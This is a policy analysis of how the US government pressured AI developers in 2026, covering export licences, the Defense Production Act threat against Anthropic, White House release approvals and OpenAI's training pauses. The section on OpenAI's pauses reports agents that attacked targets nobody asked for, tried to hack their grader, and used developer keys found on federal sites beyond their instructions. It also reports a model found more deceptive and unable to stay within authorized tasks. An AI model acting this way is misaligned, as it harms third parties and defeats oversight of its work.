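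Licenses to export chips give officials influence over the chipmakers. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. The deal showed that officials would charge for a license and that chipmakers would pay to reach a large market. In principle, officials could ask for something other than money, for example by suggesting that a license would come sooner if the chipmaker filled a particular AI developer's orders last.

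The 2025 deal did not require the chipmakers to turn away any American customer. Demanding that they refuse to supply a developer would also raise the free speech problem in *Vullo* if the purpose was to punish the developer's views. Developers depend on the same export licenses in a more ordinary way when they want to use data centers abroad, because sending American chips there may require a license.

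The government has also sought shares in companies. In August 2025 Intel announced that the government would take a stake of about 10 percent, paid for mostly with grants it had already promised the company. The government did not get a seat on Intel's board. Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign just two weeks before the announcement, which shows how quickly a public attack on a company could turn into a deal with it.

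A similar stake in Anthropic would not give the government control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, so even a buyer of all the other voting shares could not outvote them. A trust with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board. This structure also limits what officials could gain by pressing Anthropic's existing investors. Google reportedly owns about 14 percent of the company, but Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold nonvoting shares.

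Google has influence through its data centers, and the government can influence Google through contracts and regulation. Nolan reported that Anthropic's prospectus also mentioned possible nationalization. That would be compulsion and would not depend on a shareholder's vote.

The government has so far mainly offered AI developers help with land and electricity. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for data centers, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory, for AI data centers and power plants. A company that builds on one of these sites leases the land from the government. Officials could refuse a lease, attach conditions to it, or approve a rival's permit first.

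For now, the federal government could hold up only some data center projects. Most American data centers are on private land, get their permits from local authorities, and use electricity from state-regulated utilities. A president who wanted to hold up a developer's construction would often need help from a governor or a county board. Federal officials have more say where a project crosses federal land or needs a federal environmental permit.

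Delaying an application could do more harm than refusing it, because a company can challenge a refusal in court but has little to challenge while the application is under review. Anthropic would have to pay for some of its computing power even if it had too few customers to use it, and a late data center would make it buy computing power on the short-term market again, which pushed it into a loss in the third quarter. Because its commitments run until 2045, it will also need permits and electricity under future presidents, and it cannot know what they will want from it.

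## What does the threat of the Defense Production Act add?

A company can refuse the government's terms without breaking the law, even if it loses contracts, permits or some of its suppliers as a result. Refusing an order under the Defense Production Act would break the law. Congress passed the act in 1950 to organize industry for the Korean War. The original version let the government requisition property and set prices and wages, but Congress let those powers expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The government can still use the act to force a company to do business.

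### What the act lets a president order

The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguished the act's everyday power, the priority order, from its much broader ones. An AI developer that received a priority order, which the government marks as "rated", would have to serve the government before other customers, but with the same product they get. Officials use these orders regularly, including for software. A priority order alone would not have helped Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, because the Pentagon already had Claude and objected only to the terms.

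The act's broader powers let a president "require acceptance and performance" of a contract by any company he finds capable of performing it. He may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. The government used allocation during the Korean War to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories, and two administrations redirected medical supplies during the pandemic. "Facilities" could arguably include data centers, so a president might be able to assign some of a developer's computing power to other work. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are uncertain.

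A Commerce Department regulation lets companies reject a rated order if it is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or if the buyer will not meet their "regularly established terms of sale or payment". But Commerce can override both exceptions, so a company would have to rely on the statute and the Constitution to resist a determined president.

Willfully disobeying a valid order under the act is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for Anthropic, but its executives would have to take the risk of prison seriously. Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the act applies to AI, expected that a company in Anthropic's position would comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. Judges sometimes grant such requests within days, but the government would have the company's compliance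 until then.

The act also lets the government collect information and finance production. President Biden used the information power in an executive order, since rescinded, that made AI developers report on their training and safety tests. That precedent makes it harder to argue that the act does not cover AI at all, but having to report on a training run is a much lighter burden than having to carry one out. The Trump administration has recently used the act to pay for energy projects from a $1 billion fund, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

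### The December deadline

Most of the act's powers are temporary. They were in force when Hegseth threatened Anthropic, because Congress had extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), then moved the expiration date to December 11.

Congress may renew the act again in the next few days. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward a package combining another stopgap with the annual defense bill, as Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. Last year's defense bill extended the act, so this one could do the same. A separate House bill would renew it for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization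 Act of 2026*.

If Congress misses the deadline to renew the Act, a threat to issue a new order will carry little weight until Congress renews it. But a company would be unwise to count on a long lapse. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, and the most recent lapse, in October and November 2025, was short.

Congress must keep renewing the Defense Production Act, so officials can lose its powers by using them too aggressively. Hegseth's threat may have made renewal harder. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, who warned that using the act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it.

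### The threat to Anthropic

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth said the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security instead of blacklisting it. By February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favor of the designation and the ban (Endrias and Rozenshtein 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*).

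The government had practical reasons not to invoke the Defense Production Act. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) warned of "a massive legal fight". OpenAI was also ready to sign, and it is hard to argue that the country must compel one company when a competitor is willing to sell.

The threat later hurt the government in court. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reasoned that invoking the act would have meant Anthropic was "essential to national security rather than a threat to it". She took this as one of the signs that officials did not really fear sabotage.

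The two positions can be partly reconciled. The Pentagon could want Claude badly and still consider it risky to depend on a supplier that keeps a say over how the military uses it. The government could remove that risk either by forcing Anthropic to supply Claude on the military's terms or by excluding the company. This explanation works only if the Pentagon's complaint was about the contract. If officials thought Anthropic might secretly tamper with its models, forcing it to keep supplying the military would increase the danger. The risk memo behind the designation called Anthropic a hostile party, which is why the earlier threat was so awkward for the government's lawyers.

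### Could the act reach the model itself?

The strength of the government's case would depend on what it orders a company to do. It might demand an existing model on new terms, a retrained model, or a model that the company has stopped training. Rozenshtein considered the first two demands and asked whether each called for an existing product or a new one.

Hegseth most likely wanted the existing model on new terms. The government's best argument is that Claude would be the same software with or without the contract's restrictions. The facts of the California case support this, since removing the usage policy would not have changed the model. The allocation power also lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service it sells and that nobody can buy Claude without the two limits, so the government would be demanding a product that does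 not exist. Bullock thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation language arguably favored the government, and that view is more convincing because the model would be technically the same without the limits.

An order that changed only the contract would leave Claude's trained refusals in place, so the government would have to demand retraining to remove them. Jones Walker described Hegseth's threat as an attempt to make Anthropic redesign its product's safety features, but the undisputed account of the meeting mentions only supplying Claude without the restrictions. If officials did demand retraining, they could cite the act's definition of services, which includes "development" of critical technology. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, also believe the government can use the act to make companies accept contracts for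 things they do not ordinarily make.

Baker replied that if Congress had meant to give the government that power, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". Anthropic could add that the Supreme Court is wary of reading vast powers into vague statutes. The Court recently rejected President Trump's main emergency tariffs on similar grounds. A magistrate judge also refused to order Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone, although the law in that case did not itself authorize the government to compel production. Anthropic could also claim that its training choices are a form of speech and that the government cannot make it build a model expressing values it rejects. The courts have not settled whether training choices are speech, but Anthropic would have the better case here, because a retrained Claude looks much more like a new product.

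Rozenshtein's distinction also applies to a company that has **stopped a training run**, though he did not discuss that case. The government could argue that training models is the developer's ordinary business. The developer would already have designed the model and built part of it, whereas Apple had never made the software the FBI wanted. Officials could compare the order to telling a shipyard to finish a ship. If the developer had promised the new model in a contract, officials could also try to demand it under the well-established priority power. OpenAI's published Pentagon terms contain no such promise.

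The developer would reply that it has no product to prioritize or allocate. It sells access to finished models and has never sold training runs, so an order to resume training would direct its research, not its sales. The order would also be hard to write, because nobody can specify in advance exactly what a training run will produce. The developer could also make the free speech argument. Under the act's current wording, its position seems stronger than the government's, and stronger than Anthropic's would have been in February. A finished model that the developer has withheld from all its customers is a closer case, because the product already exists.

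No court has decided whether the act can make a company supply something it does not already sell. Whether the government could compel retraining or restarting depends on the answer. Its power to demand new terms would also depend on it if a judge agreed with Anthropic that Claude without restrictions is a different product.

### How an untested power changes the bargaining

Officials can benefit from this uncertainty without going to court, because the company has to decide how to respond before it knows how a judge would rule. Baker observed that sometimes "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result through discussion.

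Suppose a company scores each outcome from 0 to 100 by how bad it would be. Agreeing to the government's terms scores 40, because the company gives up its restrictions but can still negotiate some safeguards. Refusing and keeping control of its model scores 10, because the company loses the contract and has to pay its lawyers. Refusing and having a court uphold an order scores 100, because the government then dictates the conditions. These scores are invented, but they illustrate how the decision depends on how likely a court is to uphold an order.

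If the company is sure the government will issue an order, and the order has a 20 percent chance of surviving in court, the expected cost of refusing is 0.2 × 100 plus 0.8 × 10, or 28. This is less than 40, so the company should refuse. The last column of the table assumes only an even chance that the government issues the order.

| Chance that the order survives in court | Expected cost of refusing if an order is certain | Expected cost of refusing if there is an even chance of an order |
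|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 28 | 19 |
| 50% | 55 | 32.5 |
| 80% | 82 | 46 |

The company should agree once the chance of survival passes one in three if an order is certain, or two in three if the government may be bluffing. Hegseth told Anthropic only that he might use the Defense Production Act, which made the threat easier to resist than a signed order would have been.

The threat also matters when the company still refuses the full demand. Without any threat, this company would accept a compromise only if it cost less than 10. If the order were certain to be issued and had a 20 percent chance of surviving in court, the company would accept a compromise that cost up to 28. Officials could win a concession by threatening an order that would probably fail in court.

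The result depends heavily on how much worse an order would be than an agreement. If the company's loss is 40 either way, refusing is better unless the order is certain to be issued and to survive in court, because the company might win and has little more to lose. A company might even prefer compulsion, since it could tell its staff and customers that it never consented. Amodei refused on grounds of conscience, which suggests that the company's loss from agreeing would have been far greater than 40. Anthropic may therefore have refused because it expected to win in court, or because it thought losing there would be no worse than giving in.

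The government is most likely to succeed when it demands new terms for a model it already uses, and least likely when it demands that a company resume training. The threat should therefore be weakest against a developer that has stopped a training run.

The government also takes a risk by going to court, because a ruling against it would show every other developer that they could safely ignore the same threat. Officials therefore have a reason to mention the act without invoking it. As long as no judge has tested the power, they can use the threat again in the next negotiation.

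## How did Washington use its influence over the pace of AI in 2026?

In early 2026, the government and AI developers argued mainly over how officials could use existing models. In June the White House also began to influence the timing of new releases by asking companies to delay them. OpenAI then halted work on its most advanced models more than once between July and September. Trump said he did not want the country to slow down, but the reporting on those pauses does not describe officials using a contract, designation or supplier to make OpenAI resume work.

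### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

In late June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Sam Altman told his staff on June 24 that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period".

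The request came out of conversations with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. Neither buys AI for the military. They worried about what attackers could do with a more capable model, and a slow release would limit the damage while OpenAI and the government learned more about the model.

Altman described this as a request, and a request creates no legal duty. But OpenAI had just seen that month's export restrictions lead Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. A similar restriction on GPT-5.6 could have stopped the whole launch, whereas a staggered release meant losing some early sales. If OpenAI agreed out of fear, it probably feared such a restriction more than the loss of its small Pentagon agreement.

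OpenAI seems to have agreed quickly. By the time Altman spoke to his staff, he was describing government approval as the plan. The company had less reason to resist than Anthropic had in February. It had to give up the choice of who got the model first, but it did not have to act against its own view of safety, because developers already released some risky models in stages, as Anthropic had done with Mythos.

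Critics objected within days. In *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*, Combs (2026) reported mounting criticism of the limits on both companies' models. The policy looked like a sudden reversal because the same administration had punished Anthropic in February for restricting what customers could do with Claude. The two positions are more consistent if officials mainly wanted the final say over who uses powerful models and for what. They thought Anthropic was claiming that control over military operations in February, before they claimed it over commercial customers in June.

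### Government approval for customers

By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a CNBC report based on two people familiar with the matter and relayed by Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The developers had previously made this decision themselves. Anthropic picked the partners who could use Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar program called Daybreak. The government now had to approve both partner lists under a program called Gold Eagle.

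The White House said that participation was "voluntary", but CNBC's sources disagreed. The White House needs no statute to run a voluntary program, and a company that dislikes a decision has nothing to appeal. But if companies take part because they expect an export restriction if they refuse, the program works like a licensing system without the rules Congress would normally write for one. A developer could still sue over a threat, but would first have to prove that somebody had made one.

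Officials had a reasonable argument for being involved. Models that can find and exploit software flaws are equally useful to people defending hospitals and banks and to people attacking them, and the government may know things about a prospective customer that a developer does not. Events later in the summer also made the concern about cyberattacks look better founded than it might have in June. But an official could also use the power to approve customers to keep a disfavored company waiting, or to let one developer sell sooner than its rival. The reporting includes no accusations that anyone did so.

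This kind of influence depends on the developer wanting to release a model. A company that keeps a model to itself has no customer list to submit. To influence such a company, officials would have to use their approval of its other models as leverage, which is possible but would be hard to justify as a cybersecurity measure.

### Safety talks and federal contracts

Contracts entered the discussion in August, when Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures and that technology firms were proposing ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. Lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

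In this case, companies had a financial reason to satisfy officials, and they responded by offering safety measures. During a pause, a developer would fear the opposite effect. An agency that might stop buying after a security failure gives its suppliers a reason to be careful, and a company could cite its government business to justify holding a model back. But a supplier that proposes safety measures to protect its contracts is also likely to listen when the same officials want something else.

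Because the measures were confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell what the companies volunteered and what the White House insisted on. A private understanding also leaves a court much less to examine. Hegseth's demands on Anthropic, by contrast, became public within weeks, and a judge later examined them line by line.

The government's own testers also moved closer to the White House. Staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News. The report raised concerns about the center's independence. That independence could matter in a dispute over a pause, where the two sides might disagree about whether a model is dangerous. If federal testers declared the model safe, officials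 could use the finding to press the company to resume. People would trust any finding less, including one that supported the company, if they believed the White House had influenced it.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down for its own reasons while these arrangements were developing. In July it became public that OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI startup. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive described a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. OpenAI stopped or delayed the following work over the next three months, by the dates on which it became public:

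| 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or delayed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| July | Development of its models | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Early August | Some internal work on a new model, Astra, and its wider release | Astra's skill at cyberattacks |
| August 18 | Training of its most advanced models | The attack and Astra's abilities |
| September 25 | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most powerful models | Its agents' behavior on government websites |
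| September 28 | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |

The Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes the September pause as the second in three months and dates the first to July, so the August steps may have been part of the first pause.

The August steps began when OpenAI paused work on its Astra model. *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the company had found Astra significantly better at cybersecurity tasks and wanted stricter safeguards before continuing. OpenAI feared that Astra might find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them on its own. Ten days later, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources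 to safety.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, gave two reasons: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. The company planned to secure the environments where it runs experiments, monitor more of the reasoning that models write out as they work, and do more alignment research.

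The September pause involved the government more directly. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. They found developer keys at the Department of Education and used them to access government data, all of which turned out to be public. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, they copied freely available information and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. OpenAI stopped training its latest models hours after the disclosure.

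OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, but gave no date. It also said it expected to "hit pause" again. On October 1 the French site Le Recul still described the pause as open-ended. Some later accounts say it lasted 11 days, which would mean that training restarted around October 6, but the length is less certain than the start date.

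Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) also pointed out how much continued unchanged. OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most powerful models and had stopped letting them use tools. Four days later it released a new model that it rated "critical" for cybersecurity, the same level that had led it, in part, to slow down in August. The pause therefore covered training and some of the company's internal use, but not releases.

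Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Amodei's call to slow down, and the president's answer

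On September 12, two weeks before OpenAI's second halt, Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly behaved agents could do together. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

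Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then coordinate internationally. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026) highlights Amodei's brief mention of a wide gap between the models customers can use and those running in the laboratories. Because of that gap, a company can slow its releases for months without slowing its research.

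The plan also needed Washington's help. Amodei noted that some ways of coordinating on pace are "legally challenging" and would require government support. Competitors who agree to produce less risk antitrust action, so officials could prevent a joint slowdown without threatening anyone, just by withholding their approval.

Later in the month, Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and agreed to share information about AI dangers, and the two governments set up a channel for discussing them. But Condon reported that Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown, and quoted him telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," Trump said. Although he refused to have the government slow the industry down, he did not tell any company that it had to speed up.

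On September 29, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord at the White House on what Trump calls "super intelligence". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the one-page document as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, pointed out that it creates no legally binding rules.

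David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The administration had accepted something close to his first step, the outside evaluators, but left out the limits on speed. The accord also left open the possibility of future "laws or regulations".

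The outside evaluators could eventually make pauses more common. An evaluator working inside a company can report a problem that its managers would have preferred to overlook, and the board then has to decide whether to continue. Basu mentions a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI chose to keep going in the spring without any pressure from Washington.

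### Did anyone make OpenAI resume?

OpenAI signed the accord with Trump at the table four days after it had stopped training, so officials had an opportunity to complain about the pause. Neither Condon's report on the pause nor Basu's account of the signing describes a demand that OpenAI resume training, or the use of any contract, designation or supplier to get it to do so.

Officials did not publicly try to end OpenAI's training pause, though the government had the means to intervene. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic on the day the pause began.

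This is mildly reassuring for a company that wants to pause briefly. It is poor evidence about a longer pause, mainly because OpenAI's pause took away nothing the government was using. The Pentagon was then moving the last of its classified work from Claude to other companies' models, including OpenAI's, and those models kept running. The Pentagon would have had far more reason to object if OpenAI had switched off the newly installed models.

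Officials would also have found it awkward to complain. OpenAI's agents had misbehaved on federal websites, and the company had warned the agencies involved. Demanding that it resume training immediately would have meant asking for more capable versions of the same agents before anyone had fixed the problem. Trump had also just agreed with Xi to cooperate on AI safety.

If the 11-day figure is right, OpenAI's pause was also too short for a dispute like the one between Hegseth and Anthropic to develop. Hegseth gave Anthropic only three days to accept his terms, which shows that the government can move quickly, but his ultimatum followed months of negotiation. OpenAI said from the start that it meant to resume, so an impatient official could get what he wanted by waiting.

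OpenAI was also the only company that stopped. A president who cares most about staying ahead of China can tolerate a short delay at one American developer as long as the others continue. He might not tolerate all of them stopping together, or one with a clear lead stopping for a year.

Officials made no public threat, but they could have made a private one. The administration spent August discussing safety measures with companies in confidence, and any mention of contracts in those talks would leave little trace. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to resume. Altman had put off selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions", but during the pause the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. If OpenAI restarted sooner than its safety staff wanted, outsiders could not tell whether officials or investors had more influence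 on the decision.

### The proposals of November

In November both companies asked for limits that would also bind their competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe differently.

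He proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic had meanwhile begun to act on these principles voluntarily, working with embedded evaluators and reportedly delaying a training run by six weeks.

Anthropic's six-week delay is even weaker evidence about government pressure than OpenAI's pauses are. Anthropic chose the delay to demonstrate a policy it wanted Congress to adopt, and customers kept the models they had. The government also had less to withhold from Anthropic as punishment than from any other developer, because the Pentagon had already excluded the company.

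OpenAI went further in one respect by arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman published on November 30. Developers would agree on the limits and would have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

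The White House had already brokered an accord that relied on companies policing themselves, and in September Trump had ruled out brakes on AI development. OpenAI tried to meet the likely objection to a ceiling by saying that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and acknowledging that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. But a ceiling works only if it sometimes makes a developer wait when it could go ahead. If American companies kept to one and Chinese companies did not, Trump would probably call it the brakes he had rejected.

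Washington can defeat both proposals by doing nothing, because Amodei's legislation needs a vote in Congress and a joint limit among competitors may need some legal protection. A company can pause on its own without either.

### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, the same month that Hegseth threatened to blacklist the company.

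Despite the timing, the known facts of the dispute give little support to the idea that the Pentagon influenced Anthropic's change to its promise about when to stop training. The Pentagon was asking Anthropic to remove two restrictions on how customers used Claude, and the promise did not limit that use. Anthropic refused the demand on February 26, which a company giving up its principles to save a contract would not do. If it hoped the change would soften officials, it failed, since Trump banned its products before the end of the month. Competition is a simpler explanation. In his essays, Amodei treats a slowdown as something developers should do together, so that no company gives up its position to a less careful one.

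Critics have called the decision a failure of safety policy. In a November 18 statement organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the signers said Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers cited the February change among their reasons. The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

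The change affects how a future pause would begin. Under the old policy, Anthropic's leaders could have told an angry official that they were bound by a rule they had published long before the dispute. Amodei's assurance that the company "would stop" depends on what he and his colleagues believe at the time, so an official who wanted Anthropic to resume could dispute that belief without asking them to break a promise.

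## What do earlier confrontations show about whether companies give way?

No AI developer has yet had to choose openly between a long pause and its standing with the government. Among companies that faced comparable choices, steelmakers in 1962 and several large law firms in 2025 gave way within days, while a telephone company in 2001 and four other law firms in 2025 refused. Google left a Pentagon project in 2018, suffered almost no consequences, and later returned to Pentagon work.

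### The 1962 steel dispute

On the evening of April 10, 1962, U.S. Steel, which made about a quarter of the country's steel, announced that it would raise prices by an average of $6 a ton at midnight. According to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Steel Announces Price Increases, Angering President Kennedy*, President John F. Kennedy had pressed labor hard that year to limit its wage demands, and the increase embarrassed him in front of his union supporters. Bethlehem Steel, the second-largest producer, and several others raised their prices the next day.

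Kennedy wanted the steel companies to withdraw their price increases, but no law let him set the price of steel. He said the increases would add about $1 billion to the cost of defense. In a 1961 letter to the companies, he had already quoted Defense Secretary Robert McNamara on how a rise of even $4 to $5 a ton would affect military costs.

McNamara then told the Pentagon and its contractors to buy, where they could, from steelmakers that had kept their old prices, and the Pentagon gave one of them, Lukens Steel, an order for submarine plate worth more than $5 million. At the same time, the Justice Department began a grand jury investigation of possible price-fixing, and FBI agents woke reporters before dawn to ask about a remark by Bethlehem's president. Kennedy accused the steel executives on television of "utter contempt" for the public. Officials also telephoned people they knew at companies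 that had not yet raised prices.

Inland Steel announced on the morning of Friday, April 13 that it would not raise its prices. Kaiser Steel also held its prices. Bethlehem withdrew its increase that afternoon, and U.S. Steel followed about two hours later, ending the dispute after three days.

The lost orders probably did the least to make U.S. Steel give way. The Lukens order was less than 0.2 percent of the company's 1961 sales of about $3.3 billion. McNamara's instruction to contractors could have cost the company much more over a year, but it had been in force for only a day or two, and few buyers had had time to act on it.

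Inland's decision threatened far more of the industry's sales. Any customer, military or not, could now buy some kinds of steel for $6 a ton less, and Bethlehem retreated within hours. U.S. Steel gave competition as a reason for its own retreat, though it also mentioned its relations with the government. Time reported that the stock market, which had just had its worst drop since the previous September, began to firm after Inland's decision and rallied in the 15 minutes after Bethlehem backed down. That fits the competition explanation, but investors may have been relieved that the fight was ending.

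The rivals' effect is harder to separate from that of the publicity and the investigation. Inland's managers made their decision after the president had attacked the companies that raised prices and after calls from officials. A grand jury can also frighten executives in a way that a lost order cannot, because they may face charges themselves. The contracts may have mattered mainly as an offer to the companies that held out, which stood to gain the orders U.S. Steel lost.

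### Qwest and the National Security Agency

On February 27, 2001, Joseph Nacchio, the chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, met officials of the National Security Agency (NSA) to discuss Groundbreaker, a large contract to modernize the agency's computer systems. By his account, the agency also asked Qwest for something the company's lawyers considered illegal. EFF, the digital rights group, describes it as a request for customers' data without a warrant. Qwest refused. On July 31, the agency awarded Groundbreaker to a team that included Verizon.

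Nacchio said this was retaliation. He made the claim while fighting an insider trading prosecution, and it became public in October 2007, six months after a jury convicted him. A Rocky Mountain News report quoted by Daily Kos (2007) said the newly released documents suggested that the NSA and other agencies had punished Qwest for refusing.

Qwest's refusal is the best-supported part of the story. Drawing on the filings, emptywheel's *Update on the Government’s Response to Nacchio* (2007) found no dispute that the agency had asked for something Qwest judged illegal, but found it unclear whether Qwest lost the Groundbreaker work because it refused. The order of events favors Nacchio's account, as do several later lawsuits that accused Verizon of cooperating with NSA surveillance.

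CBS News' *Revenge Of The NSA?* pointed out that companies lose contracts for all sorts of reasons, and that Nacchio, who was trying to stay out of prison, had an obvious motive to find a sinister one. A government account unsealed later that month contradicted him, according to Henson's *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations* (2007). No jury weighed the two accounts. The trial judge let Nacchio say that he had left the February meeting optimistic about revenue from the NSA, but did not let him describe what else had happened there, ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* reported.

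That optimism fits awkwardly with the retaliation claim. Nacchio's defense relied on it to explain why he had thought Qwest's shares were sound. If he was still hopeful after refusing, nobody at the meeting can have threatened him very clearly, and he must have inferred the retaliation later, when the work went elsewhere. Boulder Weekly's *Nacchio’s trial, defense and conviction* also doubted that the government contracts were large enough to explain his confidence. Qwest had told investors to expect more than $21 billion in revenue for 2001, and the contracts he described were worth hundreds of millions.

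The evidence doesn't establish that the NSA retaliated, but losing the contract did not make Qwest give way. When the government sought customers' calling records after the September 11 attacks, Nacchio refused again, according to his lawyer. In 2008, Congress protected the companies that had reportedly agreed, giving them immunity from the resulting lawsuits.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 the pressure on Google came from its own staff, over Project Maven, a new Pentagon program that used AI to identify people and objects in drone video. Google's role became public in March, and more than 3,000 employees soon signed a letter asking the company to leave the program and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. On June 1, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later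 Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

The Pentagon let Google leave Maven and continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir. It did not exclude Google from other work. General Joseph Dunford, then the country's top military officer, complained publicly that Google's research in China indirectly helped the Chinese military, and Trump repeated the complaint. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met both men in March 2019, and Trump said afterwards that Pichai was committed to the American military. In February 2020, the Pentagon also adopted its own ethical principles for AI, partly to win back engineers who distrusted it.

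Google was able to leave its Pentagon contract easily. The contract was small, reportedly worth at least $9 million at first, although managers had hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. Google finished the promised work and gave nine months' notice. Unlike Anthropic in 2026, it did not ask for a say in what the Pentagon did next.

The employees' victory did not last. In October 2018 Google declined to bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, citing its principles among other reasons, but it won a share of the successor contract in 2022. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance and argued that democracies should lead in AI. It then entered into the 2026 agreement on classified work.

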